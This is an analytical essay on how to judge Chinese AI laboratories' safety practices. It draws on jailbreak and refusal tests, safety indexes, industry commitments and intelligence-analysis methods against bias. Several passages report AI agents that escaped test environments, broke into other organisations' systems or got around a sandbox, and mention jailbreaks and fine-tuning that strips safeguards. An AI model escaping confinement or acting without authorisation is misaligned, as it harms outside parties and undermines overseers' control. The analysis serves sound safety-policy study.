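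Newer models may refuse more requests. Within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, a user complained in *More refusals than 5.2*, a thread on the model's Hugging Face page, that it refused more often than the previous version. The user said the refusals used the same language and reasoning as Anthropic's Claude, and guessed that Z.ai had trained on Claude's answers. One user's complaint is weak evidence, and if the guess is right, the refusals may owe more to Anthropic's work than to Z.ai's.

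Models can also refuse too much. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it turned to GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading American models had made them decline to help. Defenders studying an attack ask many of the same questions as attackers. More seriously, refusals hardly matter once a skilled attacker can download the model and retrain it. Remler notes that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can cheaply remove even strong safeguards, and that American open-weight models have this weakness too. The most important decision about an open-weight model is whether to release it.

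### Tests that cover both countries

Anthropic and Remler mostly compare Chinese models with the best American ones. The Beijing organisation Concordia AI compares a wider range of models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitor. The monitor's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 leading developers from several countries and tested their models for risks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia, which also publishes *AI Safety in China*, has an interest in showing that China and the United States have much in common, but its results put two American companies clearly ahead.

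*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that only Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models kept consistently low risk scores in all four areas. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell in hacking, biology and chemistry. Hunyuan's biological risk rose steeply. The sharp rise in loss-of-control risk came from the Grok models of xAI, an American developer.

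Concordia AI also tried 31 jailbreaking methods on each model. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 for resisting them, and Claude and GPT were the only families that always did. Only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty, which Concordia AI treats as an early warning of loss of control, and 30% scored below 50. Across all 15 developers, two companies do unusually well and many others, from both countries, do not. An analyst who compared DeepSeek only with Claude would miss this and conclude that weak safety was a Chinese problem.

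Concordia AI's risk scores reflect both what a model can do and how safely it behaves, so a score can rise when a model becomes more capable, even if its safeguards stay the same. AI Safety in China reported in August 2026 that risk scores had risen severalfold, but that alone does not mean developers had become less careful.

The Future of Life Institute's index also covers both countries, and its graders score companies from 0 to 4.3. The institute gives its graders a summary of Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies by American and European habits. One of the seven graders, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. These are the overall scores from July 2026, with the grades in three of the six areas.

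| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

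The three Chinese companies average 0.74 points and the five American-owned ones 1.78. That gap of about one point is half the gap between Anthropic and xAI, which are both American. A buyer who knows only that a model is American therefore knows less about its developer's safety practice than the national averages suggest.

The Chinese companies also do better on current harms, the category that relies least on what companies say about themselves. Its grades depend largely on how the models perform on outside benchmarks and on what harm they are known to have done. Z.ai and Alibaba finish just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind in this category, and ahead of Meta and xAI. All three Chinese companies fail on risk assessment, which depends on what companies disclose about their testing. The comparison is rough because the current harms grade also covers privacy and military contracts, but it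 suggests that a good part of the Chinese companies' low overall score comes from how little they disclose.

### From refusals to the rest of a laboratory's practice

An analyst who accepts that Chinese laboratories publish little and that many of their models are easy to misuse might infer that they are careless about everything else, including how they control the systems they use in-house. The inference would be sound if the same attitude lay behind all of a company's safety decisions. That attitude could be the view of safety as compliance that Graylin and colleagues heard about. The Future of Life Institute's graders also complained of this view, and called deference to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

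Some of CAISI's results fit this account. CAISI ran copies of the models on its own machines, asked them 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and measured how often the answers repeated Communist Party talking points. In Chinese, R1 scored 9.3%, and R1-0528, which DeepSeek released four months later, scored 25.7%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. R1-0528 had therefore moved towards the Party's line, yet it was vulnerable to a well-known jailbreak. If DeepSeek did this on purpose, it could change its model's behaviour on subjects the authorities cared about, and weak safeguards against hacking would reflect its priorities more than its abilities. Remler thinks much of the repetition of Party talking points is deliberate, but that some may come unplanned from the training data.

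The compliance account explains less than it seems to, however. Remler writes that Chinese regulations nominally require safeguards against biological misuse. If laboratories just followed the rules, they would have built and tested such safeguards. Either the regulator does not enforce that part of the rules, or companies send it results that they don't publish. Outside analysts can't tell which, and the two possibilities imply different things about Chinese practice.

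Several recent steps also go beyond what the rules are known to require. The most informative is Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 the company said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai accepted this delay in a fast-moving market for a reason that would make sense to Western safety researchers, and a company that did not care about misuse would have been unlikely to do so. But it might have done it for publicity, since on the same day it presented the model as a "shield" for defenders and announced free scans for open-source software.

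The same release contains the best evidence for recklessness. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, and released them anyway. Z.ai knew about the danger, so whether it acted recklessly depends on how much the two-week delay helped defenders and how much more harm the model lets attackers do. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, so two weeks looks short. American developers of open-weight models take a similar risk, and some may not delay at all.

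Moonshot's limits on Kimi's use for hacking, which Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October, came after British and American testers had published their criticism of Kimi K3. The timing suggests that Moonshot responds to outside pressure. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, which the newsletter covered the same month, is weaker evidence of the company's attitude, because even a careless company wants products that don't cheat. But whatever their reasons, DeepSeek's engineers must be studying one of the misbehaviours that alignment researchers worry about. ByteDance's new safety department could be important or trivial, because the news of its creation doesn't establish what it does, and in a Chinese company such a department might work mainly on political content.

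Remarks by executives deserve the least weight. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have recently made public statements stressing safety evaluation and responsible deployment. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct, and there is no reason to trust Chinese executives more.

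The Chinese laboratories are hard to treat as a single group. In 2026 Z.ai delayed a release over the risk of misuse and answered the institute's survey. DeepSeek did not answer the survey and received an overall F. Inferring Z.ai's habits from DeepSeek's jailbreak results is the same mistake as judging Anthropic by xAI.

### Accidents at American laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI do better than Chinese laboratories on misuse. Critics of Chinese laboratories usually assume that American ones are better at the things that matter most, but the events of 2026 make this much less clear for loss of control. That year the public learned that models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had taken unauthorised actions. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during tests that the company believed were sealed off.

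The companies responsible include the two San Francisco laboratories with the best refusal rates and the highest grades for safety, so how a laboratory's public models answer dangerous questions is a poor guide to its internal controls. Training a model to refuse to help someone build a bomb does not keep an agent inside its test environment. Weak refusals in Chinese models therefore cannot prove that their developers have poor internal controls, though they may still be some evidence of them.

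Fewer Chinese incidents are known. The Future of Life Institute records one at Alibaba Cloud, in which an AI agent acted without permission, and the institute's graders thought Alibaba had "properly addressed it". Kimi K3 got around a sandbox during testing at UK AISI, and foreigners might never have heard of it if British testers had not been watching.

Comparing the two lists directly would be misleading, because the number of accidents the public hears about depends on both how many happen and what share becomes public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American laboratories had 10 accidents, of which five became public, while Chinese laboratories had 20, of which one became public. The public record would show more American accidents, although the Chinese laboratories had twice as many. With other numbers, the Chinese laboratories could be the safer ones.

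Differences in capability also make the comparison harder. Lawfare puts Kimi K3 level with American frontier models from about six months earlier, based on a joint British and American evaluation. It also reports that almost every AI researcher its writers talked to in China complained of a shortage of computing power. A laboratory with weaker agents and fewer chips to run them on should have fewer serious accidents even if it takes no more care, and its record may get worse as its models improve.

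Defenders of the American laboratories can reasonably reply that disclosing accidents is part of safety practice. When OpenAI describes how its agents got out of a test environment, every other laboratory can check its own for the same flaw. The operators at Three Mile Island would have benefited from a clear warning about the valve failure at Davis-Besse. By this standard, a company that hides its accidents is less safe than one that reports the same accidents, because its competitors go on to repeat the accidents it hid.

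American companies have also let outsiders examine their internal models. In early 2026, four major developers each shared their most capable internal model with METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. They also gave METR the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarises the process. No Chinese laboratory is known to have given outsiders comparable access. But each company in METR's assessment could strike out claims before publication, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing that it had taken part. The published findings are therefore probably somewhat biased in the companies' favour.

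The reply is weaker than it might seem, because disclosure helps prevent future accidents but doesn't undo past ones, and American companies have weaknesses in other areas. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run trials to measure how much its flagship model would help a person do harm, and that almost none had its safety tests independently reviewed. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing its models only after staff had been using them widely for some time. If a Chinese company had admitted this, critics would probably have cited it as evidence of recklessness.

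Chinese laboratories with no accidents to report could still publish how they confine their agents and how they would detect an escape. Publishing this would be better evidence of care than a clean record.

### What the evidence covers

The public evidence is strongest on misuse safeguards in released models and on how much developers disclose. Tests by American, British and Chinese organisations all found that safeguards were weak in many leading Chinese models through 2025 and the first half of 2026. They were much weaker than those in Claude and GPT, but little or no weaker than those in the rest of the industry. GLM-5.3 and the new limits on Kimi suggest that some Chinese companies were strengthening their safeguards by the autumn. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai disclose less than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though Z.ai discloses more than it used to.

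The evidence on testing before release is incomplete. Z.ai evidently tested GLM-5.3 for hacking ability, but the collapse in refusals at Tencent, ByteDance and MiniMax suggests those companies tested badly or ignored what they found. Outsiders don't know whether most Chinese developers check their models for biological risks.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether Chinese laboratories as a group are reckless about losing control of their systems. The institute's graders credited Z.ai with some measures against the risks of using its own models in-house, but gave all three Chinese companies an F for their preparations against existential risk, as they did Meta, xAI and Mistral. Outsiders know of no Chinese accident like the one at Hugging Face, but they would probably not know if there had been one. A critic can fairly say that DeepSeek was careless about misuse in 2025, and can argue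 that Z.ai was reckless to release GLM-5.3's weights. But anyone who is confident that Chinese laboratories as a group are reckless about losing control is relying on something other than direct evidence.

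## Confirmation bias and evidence that fits both views

People who already think Chinese laboratories are reckless and people who think they are careful can both find plenty of indirect evidence for their view, often citing the same facts. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence so that it supports what one already believes. It makes both mirror-imaging and the presumption of recklessness harder to correct.

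### How the bias works

Confirmation bias takes three forms, and an analyst can have one without the others. Selective search means looking only where one is likely to find support for a belief. An analyst who distrusts DeepSeek might look up every jailbreak of its models but never look for its research on reward hacking, and everything she reports could still be accurate. Slanted reading means interpreting an ambiguous fact to suit one's belief, as when one reader takes ByteDance's new safety department as a sign of sincere concern about safety and another takes it for a censorship office. Unequal scrutiny means holding unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence.

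Jack Davis's essay, which Bruce reprints, has a good example of unequal scrutiny. A decade after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, the man who had supervised the CIA's Arab-Israeli military analysts explained how they failed to foresee the attack. They had been alert to the possibility of war, but decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When it appeared, they waited for another, and then for one more, by which time the war had begun.

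Davis thought experts were especially exposed. In the weeks before the same war, the chairman of the agencies' warning committee twice wanted to raise an alarm. Each time he consulted the CIA's Middle East experts and gave way because they had long specialized in the region and he had not. Experts usually expect things to go on as before, and because they are usually right, the expectation is hard to give up.

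### The capital punishment experiment

Davis conceded that anecdotes are no substitute for controlled experiments. The best-known experiment is by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross, who had also run the sandwich-board study. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), they recruited 48 students. Half supported capital punishment and believed it deterred murder, and the other half opposed it and doubted that it did.

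Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For half the students, the before-and-after study found that the penalty deterred murder and the neighbours study found that it didn't. For the rest, the researchers swapped the findings, so among students who held the same view, each method supported that view for some and contradicted it for others.

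Students on both sides rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing, whichever method it used. Although everyone had read equally mixed evidence, supporters of the death penalty reported becoming more favourable to it and opponents less favourable.

Lord and his colleagues did not think it irrational to doubt an unwelcome study. If a bathroom scale shows that you lost ten kilos overnight, you should doubt the scale. The students' mistake was that, after marking a study down because it contradicted their belief, they treated the lopsided evidence that remained as new support for the same belief.

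Later work supports only part of this. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Arthur Miller and colleagues, 1993) describes similar experiments that produced the same lopsided ratings. But students' views seemed to harden mainly when they reported the change themselves, and much less when the researchers compared attitudes measured before and after. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, 2020) describes three survey experiments, one of them on capital punishment, which showed no sign that contrary evidence pushed people further into their original view.

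People judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, but they don't usually become more extreme when they see strong evidence against their views. This is mildly encouraging for intelligence work, because an analyst who sees a clear fact will probably move some way towards it. But unlike survey respondents, analysts may have published forecasts to defend, and those who study AI safety practice seldom get clear facts.

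### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical ones and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found none of this. The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed to explain the error, accepted in its *Case Study* that the analysts had started from a reasonable suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the past, and after the 1991 Gulf War the agencies had discovered a nuclear programme far more advanced than any of them had estimated, which taught them that Iraq was good at hiding things.

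The commission objected to how analysts applied the lesson. Their suspicion "hardened into a presumption", and they began to require evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. Some took contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

Iraq had been buying high-strength aluminium tubes, for example, and most agencies decided they were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said it wanted them for rockets, and analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would have said the same whether or not it was true, so analysts were right not to take its word for it, but they should not have counted the denial as evidence of deceit either. The matching dimensions were better evidence, because Iraq had declared those rockets years before anyone argued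 about the tubes.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who reviewed the failure in *Why Intelligence Fails*, thought it odd that the agencies did not reassess when United Nations inspectors returned and found nothing. The inspectors visited a suspected key biological weapons site and saw the tubes being used as rocket parts, though it is unclear how much detail they passed to the CIA. Jervis suspected that by then many analysts knew war was coming and had stopped examining the evidence carefully.

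He doubted that political pressure explained the original error, because the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war had made it too. In 2004 a US Senate committee also blamed a collective presumption. According to the summary by Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the committee found this presumption so strong that the agencies did not use their formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions.

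Jervis thought the analysts should have asked whether anything besides forbidden weapons could explain Saddam Hussein's refusal to cooperate with inspectors. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the Americans would react. He therefore had a reason not to cooperate even without the weapons.

### When missing evidence counts

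The analysts' reasoning was close to the sound point that an unsuccessful search deserves little weight if a state is good at hiding things. But, as with Team B's missing submarine detectors, finding nothing can't strengthen the suspicion. An analyst who thought it 70% likely that Iraq had a weapons programme, and gave inspectors a 10% chance of finding it if it existed, should have lowered her estimate to about 68% when they found nothing.

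Small drops in the estimate also add up. After 20 fruitless visits, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the estimate should be about 22%. It would fall less if Iraq could move things before the inspectors arrived, because the same tactic would defeat the other visits too. An analyst who believed Iraq could do this could have said how many failed visits would change her mind.

Missing evidence can be grounds for suspicion, but only if an innocent party would have the evidence and no reason to withhold it. A shop that has passed a fire inspection will normally show the certificate when asked, so a shopkeeper who won't show it probably doesn't have one. Iraq met neither condition, because it had destroyed weapons in 1991 without keeping full records, and its fear of Iran gave it a reason to withhold evidence.

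Even a Chinese company that tests its models carefully has a reason to withhold the results, because Americans could cite a published weakness as grounds for restricting its products. But if it refused to share the results confidentially with a tester it had chosen itself, few innocent explanations would remain.

### The safety commitments of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect their data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and do safety research.

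The hopeful reading is that Chinese companies had accepted the same duties as Western ones. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that the text closely resembled the commitments Western developers had made at a summit in Seoul that May, sometimes word for word. He also noted that China's industry ministry guides the alliance, whose earlier recommendations were the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Signatories might have expected this promise to become law too.

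A sceptic can use the same facts, since a company finds it hard to refuse a request backed by a ministry. The Chinese promise was also easier to make because it leaves out the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments. According to MLex (2025), signatories to those had to define which risks would be intolerable and, in extreme cases, not develop or release a model at all. Singer suggests that Beijing left this out because it did not want to look as though it was restraining AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

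What the companies did after making the promise is better evidence than the promise itself. They had promised to let experts attack each model before release, a practice called red-teaming. Five months later, DeepSeek released R1-0528, which was vulnerable to a well-known jailbreak. This suggests that the company skipped the red-teaming, did it badly or ignored the results.

There is less evidence about the other signatories. CAICT, which leads the project, collected descriptions of how companies were carrying out the commitments and published summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found these too generic to give much insight into any one company. Western companies are a poor standard of comparison, since AI Frontiers describes compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide. It adds, however, that none of the Chinese companies that signed them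 had fulfilled them.

CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) began the project's second round at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. It added promises to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk fields and to share good practice internationally. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this round. A critic could say that DeepSeek was backing away from safety, while a defender could say that it had already signed and did not need to sign again.

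Both explanations assume that DeepSeek dropped off the list of signatories, which may not have happened. Concordia AI reported that five companies had joined the original 17, which would leave DeepSeek on the list. The published framework names no companies. To settle this, an analyst would have to find out whether CAICT asked the original companies to sign again and whether any declined.

DeepSeek also did not answer the Future of Life Institute's safety survey that month. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists no response from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta either, so DeepSeek's silence may not be a second sign of evasiveness. xAI, which later received some of the lowest grades in the institute's index, did respond.

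### What a signature is worth

A signature should change an analyst's estimate only a little. Suppose a careful company would sign with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.6, because the ministry is hard to refuse. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. An analyst who thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless (odds of 1 to 1) should move to odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that it is careful.

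On the same numbers, a refusal would be much more informative than a signature. A careful company would refuse with probability 0.1 and a careless one with probability 0.4, so a refusal would lower the chance that the company is careful from 50% to 20%. A critic who thinks careful companies nearly always sign can consistently give little weight to 17 signatures and a lot to one refusal, even if this looks like bias. So it matters whether DeepSeek refused anything. If nobody asked it to sign again, its absence from the second round is not evidence either way.

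Counting the same evidence several times is a more serious error. An analyst who followed the project until July 2025 could have noted the signatures, the expanded framework and the list of 43 practices. If she started from even odds and treated these as three independent signs that a company was careful, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, she would reach odds of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%.

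But CAICT ran all of it as one campaign, so a company that had signed in December would probably have gone along with the rest, whatever its habits. If a careful signatory would take each later step with probability 0.95 and a careless one with probability 0.9, each step has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. The odds then end at about 1.7 to 1, or 63%.

American intelligence agencies made this mistake over Iraq. The WMD Commission found that frequent reports on one topic in the president's daily briefing gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from the same source. Much of the case on biological weapons rested on one man, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. Jervis defends combining doubtful reports, arguing that several can together be quite convincing if each has some chance of being true. He is right when the reports could be wrong independently of each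 other, but three reports that all depend on Curveball's word would be wrong together.

### The benchmark that narrowed and widened

Each side can also cite CAICT's safety benchmark, which began in 2024 with a broad range of topics. In 2025 CAICT published results only on hallucination and the security of models that write code. On 10 February 2026 it released version 2.0, which, according to AI Safety in China, added tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests of agents and of AI in industries such as energy and finance.

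A sceptic can say that the narrow results of 2025 reflected what Chinese officials really cared about, and that the new list is for show. A sympathiser can say that CAICT only published the tests that industry found most useful in 2025, and that the new list shows its real concerns. Each treats the change that fits their view as sincere and the other as unimportant. Someone who thought published topics were a fair guide would have lowered their estimate of CAICT's concern in 2025 and raised it in 2026.

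Jeffrey Ding's mistake about the benchmark, which he later withdrew, shows how easily a reader can find support for a belief. When he wrote ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he had already noticed that the benchmark's published results were shrinking. The part of CAICT's report he had read gave benchmark results only for hallucination, which fitted that pattern, and he missed the coding tests. He told readers that he was only partway through the report, so they could discount the claim. He was also partly right, since hallucination and coding together are still much less than the benchmark covered at first.

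The list of topics in version 2.0 is easy to write. CAICT's first results for 2026 covered agents on personal devices, and the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the list. It invited companies to register for assessment in June and July and promised them certificates. If every company that registered received one, that would suggest the benchmark was mainly a service to industry. Poor results on deception or loss of control, published with the models' names, would be hard to explain if the benchmark were only for show, but CAICT has usually left the names out.

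### Disagreeing without bias

Two people can reason carefully from the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose one analyst thinks it 20% likely that a company is careful, another thinks it 80% likely, and both accept that a signature is 1.5 times as likely from a careful company as from a careless one. After the company signs, the first should move to 27% and the second to 86%, which leaves them almost 60 points apart. If the company instead did something 20 times as likely from a careful company as from a careless one, they should move to 83% and 99%. Lasting disagreement about Chinese laboratories may therefore come from weak evidence, even if both sides are reasoning well.

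Unbiased people can even move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, as Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed mathematically in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014). One analyst may assume that companies sign because they care about safety. Another may assume that the ministry presses hardest on the companies that worry it most, and so see a signature as a bad sign. Their disagreement is about how the ministry works, and evidence about that could bring their views closer.

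Deciding how much weight to give a piece of evidence only after seeing which side it helps is a sign of bias. An analyst who holds the unanswered survey against DeepSeek, for instance, should be able to explain why she does not hold it against Anthropic. Anthropic publishes much more about its safety work, which might justify the difference, but its being an American company would not.

Announcing a test in advance makes such adjustments harder, but only if the test is precise. In June 2025 Carnegie Endowment researchers called the Shanghai conference an early litmus test of CnAISDA's influence, and said they would look at how seriously top leaders engaged with safety and whether concrete commitments followed. At the conference Premier Li Qiang called for humans to keep control of AI, and CnAISDA launched the expanded framework. A sympathiser could call that a pass, while a sceptic could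 answer that Li's main messages were very similar to the previous year's and that the commitments were still voluntary and vague.

### Whom analysts hear from

An analyst should take her starting odds from base rates, but she often takes them from the people she meets and the texts she reads. Foreign AI safety researchers mostly meet the Chinese experts who share their concerns. At the Shanghai conference of 2025, Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance among more than 100 smaller events. A visitor who attended only those 16 could have overestimated how much attention these topics get in China.

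Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in five Chinese AI specialists worries about loss of control, and that those who worry are eight times as likely to attend meetings with foreigners. Two thirds of the specialists a foreigner meets would then be worried. Meeting more of them would not correct the overestimate, because the expected share would be the same after a hundred conversations as after ten. Officials may also adapt what they say to foreign listeners. Colville, in *China Chatbot 26*, described the conference as a masterclass in signalling about AI to an international audience.

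An unrepresentative expert can still matter if powerful people listen to him. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned the conference that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human prediction and control. His opinion matters more than a randomly chosen specialist's, though outsiders don't know whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

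Analysts who study the Chinese armed forces have the opposite problem. They read articles in officers' journals, such as the 58 that CSET studied, and officers write mostly about winning wars. An analyst could read these journals for years without finding a paper on how to keep a civilian chatbot honest. A Chinese analyst who learned about American AI only from Pentagon publications would miss most American work on alignment for the same reason.

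Governments also influence who talks to whom. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the main organisations that bring Chinese AI researchers together, on a trade blacklist. The list does not forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage Americans from contacting the academy. If so, Americans will hear less from one of the best sources on what Chinese engineers think.

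Many of the people who interpret the evidence benefit from a particular reading of it. American laboratories that want tighter chip controls or lighter regulation at home benefit if Chinese developers look reckless. Advocacy groups that want an international agreement benefit if Beijing looks like a partner who takes the danger seriously, while those that want America to stay ahead benefit if it doesn't. Chinese companies that want chips and foreign customers benefit if they look careful. Each can find enough true facts to support its preferred reading without lying.

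An interested party's claim is weak evidence if the party would make it whether or not it was true. Claims that go against the speaker's interest, such as CAICT's criticism of Chinese coding models, are stronger evidence. Similarly, Jervis noticed that American intelligence agencies were more accurate about Iraq when they contradicted White House policy, as they did by denying that Saddam had worked with al-Qaeda, than when they supported it. He acknowledged that this may have been a coincidence.

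## Structured analytic techniques applied to the question

Knowing about a bias does little to remove it. Heuer compares biases to optical illusions, which still fool people who know how they work. American intelligence agencies therefore teach structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's assumptions and reasoning easier to challenge.

Heuer devised the best-known structured analytic technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), for CIA analysts facing particularly difficult problems. After intelligence failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a 2004 law requiring the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, to put someone in charge of checking that their reports were objective and well reasoned. According to the government web page *IC Analytic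 Standards*, ODNI set common standards in 2007 and approved revisions in 2015 and 2023. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, distinguish information from assumptions, weigh plausible alternatives and name developments that would change their judgment.

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* describes twelve techniques that help counter mirror-imaging and other biases. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) adds others, as does the *Red Team Handbook* from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), a US Army school that trains people to challenge their own side's plans.

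The techniques correct different biases. A key assumptions check identifies the beliefs analysts use to fill gaps, so it can catch both mirror-imaging and the presumption of recklessness. Red hat analysis, in which analysts reason as the adversary would, counters mirror-imaging. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), devil's advocacy and indicators stated in advance counter confirmation bias. A quality-of-information check stops analysts from counting one report several times, and assumption reversal makes them consider the opposite of what they already believe.

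### Key assumptions check

An analyst can word a question so that it assumes the answer. The Defense Intelligence Agency gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example, and says that with practice it takes only five or ten minutes to find a better wording. "Why do Chinese laboratories neglect safety?" has the same fault. So does "Which alignment methods do Chinese laboratories use to control their strongest models?", because it assumes that they try to control them. A better question is what Chinese laboratories do to keep their strongest models under control, and how outsiders would know.

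The CIA teaches the key assumptions check in four steps. The analyst writes down her current judgment. She lists every premise it needs, including those she has never stated. She asks why each premise must be true and when it might fail. Then she keeps only the premises that must be true for the judgment to hold.

Suppose two analysts at an American laboratory have to estimate what would happen if China stole the weights of the laboratory's best model. The first writes that the Chinese developer would confine the model about as well as the Americans do. Her judgment needs four premises:

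1. Chinese engineers would see that the model might act against their wishes.
2. They would have the staff and computing power to guard against this.
3. Their managers would accept the delay.
4. The American laboratory confines the model well.

The second analyst writes that the developer would confine the model badly. He also needs four:

1. Chinese developers take few precautions that they don't publish.
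2. A developer whose public models are easy to misuse is careless in-house too.
3. Test results from 2025 still describe these developers.
4. The government would leave the developer to handle the model as it liked.

The first analyst's first premise is fairly safe, since nearly everyone who trains advanced models sees them cheat. Her second is doubtful because Chinese laboratories complain of a chip shortage, although a state willing to steal a model might also supply the chips. She has little evidence for the third. Analysts can easily overlook the fourth because it concerns their own side. If it is false, the developer might confine the model as well as the Americans do, but that would not be reassuring.

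The second analyst's premises look weaker. Chinese developers must give their regulator documents that foreigners never see. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the best refusal rates in the industry, and their agents still got into other organisations' systems. Z.ai has changed its behaviour since 2025. And a government that had stolen a model would have its own reasons to keep it from leaking, though preventing theft is different from controlling what the model does.

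Both analysts also assumed that a commercial developer would receive the model, and because they agreed, neither noticed the assumption. The model might instead go to an army institute, and there is almost no public evidence about the precautions such an institute takes. Colleagues who check each other's work tend to miss assumptions they share, so it helps to include someone from another field.

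ODNI asks analysts to state an assumption explicitly when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in their information, and to explain what follows if it is wrong. Here both analysts should say that their estimates apply only to a commercial developer.

### Quality-of-information check

In a quality-of-information check, analysts evaluate the evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency tells them to judge a source and its information separately, because an excellent source can pass on third- or fourth-hand information. It also warns of circular reporting, in which several reports repeat one original. For open sources, analysts should ask who wrote the report and why, who translated it, and whether the translator knew the subject.

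An analyst checking the claim that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests first traces it to its source. Anthropic's policy paper cites a test run by CAISI, a US government body, so CAISI's report is first-hand and the paper is second-hand. She then reads CAISI's report to see what the test measured. The testers used a known jailbreak, a detail that others can easily omit when they repeat the number.

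Next she counts the independent observations. CAISI's report, Anthropic's paper and the newspaper coverage of the report all rest on one test. British testers made a separate observation when they got past DeepSeek's safeguards by repeating their requests, and the Chinese think tank CAICT made another when it found weak safeguards in most of the coding models it tested. She has three observations that point the same way, though the number of articles might have suggested more.

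The claim that Chinese regulators understand safety as security and information control is harder to trace. Graylin and colleagues heard it from contacts close to the regulators. If those contacts heard it from officials, it is third-hand for the reader. Several contacts who had spoken to the same official would count as one source. An analyst could ask Graylin whether each contact had dealt with the regulators directly, and what Chinese words they used. Until she knows, she can rate Graylin highly as a source but the claim only moderately. The claim also fits China's published rules for generative AI, which gives it some support independent of the contacts.

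### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer observes that analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right and check whether the evidence supports it. Often it does, because the same evidence would support other answers too. His procedure makes them compare several answers at once, in eight steps:

1. List the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and things one would expect to see but hasn't seen.
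3. Draw a matrix and rate each item against every hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary, and remove items that do not help to choose between them.
5. Rank the hypotheses by looking for evidence against each.
6. Ask how far the ranking depends on a few items, and check those again.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the unlikely ones.
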